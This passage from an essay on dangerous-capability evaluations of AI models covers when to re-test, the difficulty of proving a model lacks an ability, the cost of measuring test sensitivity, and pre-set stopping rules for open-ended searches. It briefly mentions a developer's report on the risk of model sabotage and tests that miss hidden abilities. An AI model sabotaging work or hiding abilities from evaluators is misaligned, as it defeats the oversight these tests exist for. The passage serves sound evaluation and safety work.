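- The open-ended search finds a dangerous ability that was not in the coverage table.
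- A change of harness greatly raises a score, which suggests that earlier tests missed some of the ability.
- The developer adds tools, allows customers to train the model further, releases its weights or lets many more copies run together.
- Someone reports a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one.

An assessor may eventually be unable to show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic came close to this point in February 2026. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models more capable than Opus 4.5, so its case for safety did not depend entirely on a doubtful claim about what the model couldn't do.

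### The cost, and when to stop searching

Measuring sensitivity would be expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra with the provider's adapter cost roughly $18,000 each. If a safety battery cost the same, testing 32 planted abilities, each with a trained copy and a comparison copy, would cost about $1.2 million, and testing 300 would cost about $11 million. These figures exclude training the copies and paying the testers. Assessors could save money by using smaller models or reusing a measured sensitivity until the tests change, but they would have to show that the result still applied to the newest model.

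Developers also have limited time for evaluations. Anthropic first required them every three months, then extended the interval to six because the shorter one led teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. A small developer with a weak model should not have to spend as much on evaluation as the largest companies, so the EU code requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk.

As the prior rises from 10% to 50%, the number of planted abilities required to show that a model lacks an ability rises almost tenfold. It may then be cheaper to stop trying to prove absence, assume that the model has the ability, and spend the money on safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model and monitoring what they do. Testing would still be needed to show that the safeguards work, since they can fail too.

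No finite search can rule out every unknown ability, because there will always be another prompt to try. A developer might therefore object to an open-ended search, since a regulator who demanded proof that no dangerous ability existed could block any model forever.

But an assessor can make a decision without proof, and can set a budget and a stopping rule before the search begins. For example, the search might end after 300 varied and independent probes in a row reveal no new dangerous ability. The assessor could then say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of further probes of the same kind would reveal one. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 probes, and the assessor can decide whether the extra assurance is worth running ten times as many.

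If the rule is fixed in advance, the developer knows what it has to pass and cannot end the search early when the results become inconvenient. If the search finds something dangerous, the assessor adds it to the coverage table, tests it directly and sets a new budget for searching further in that area.
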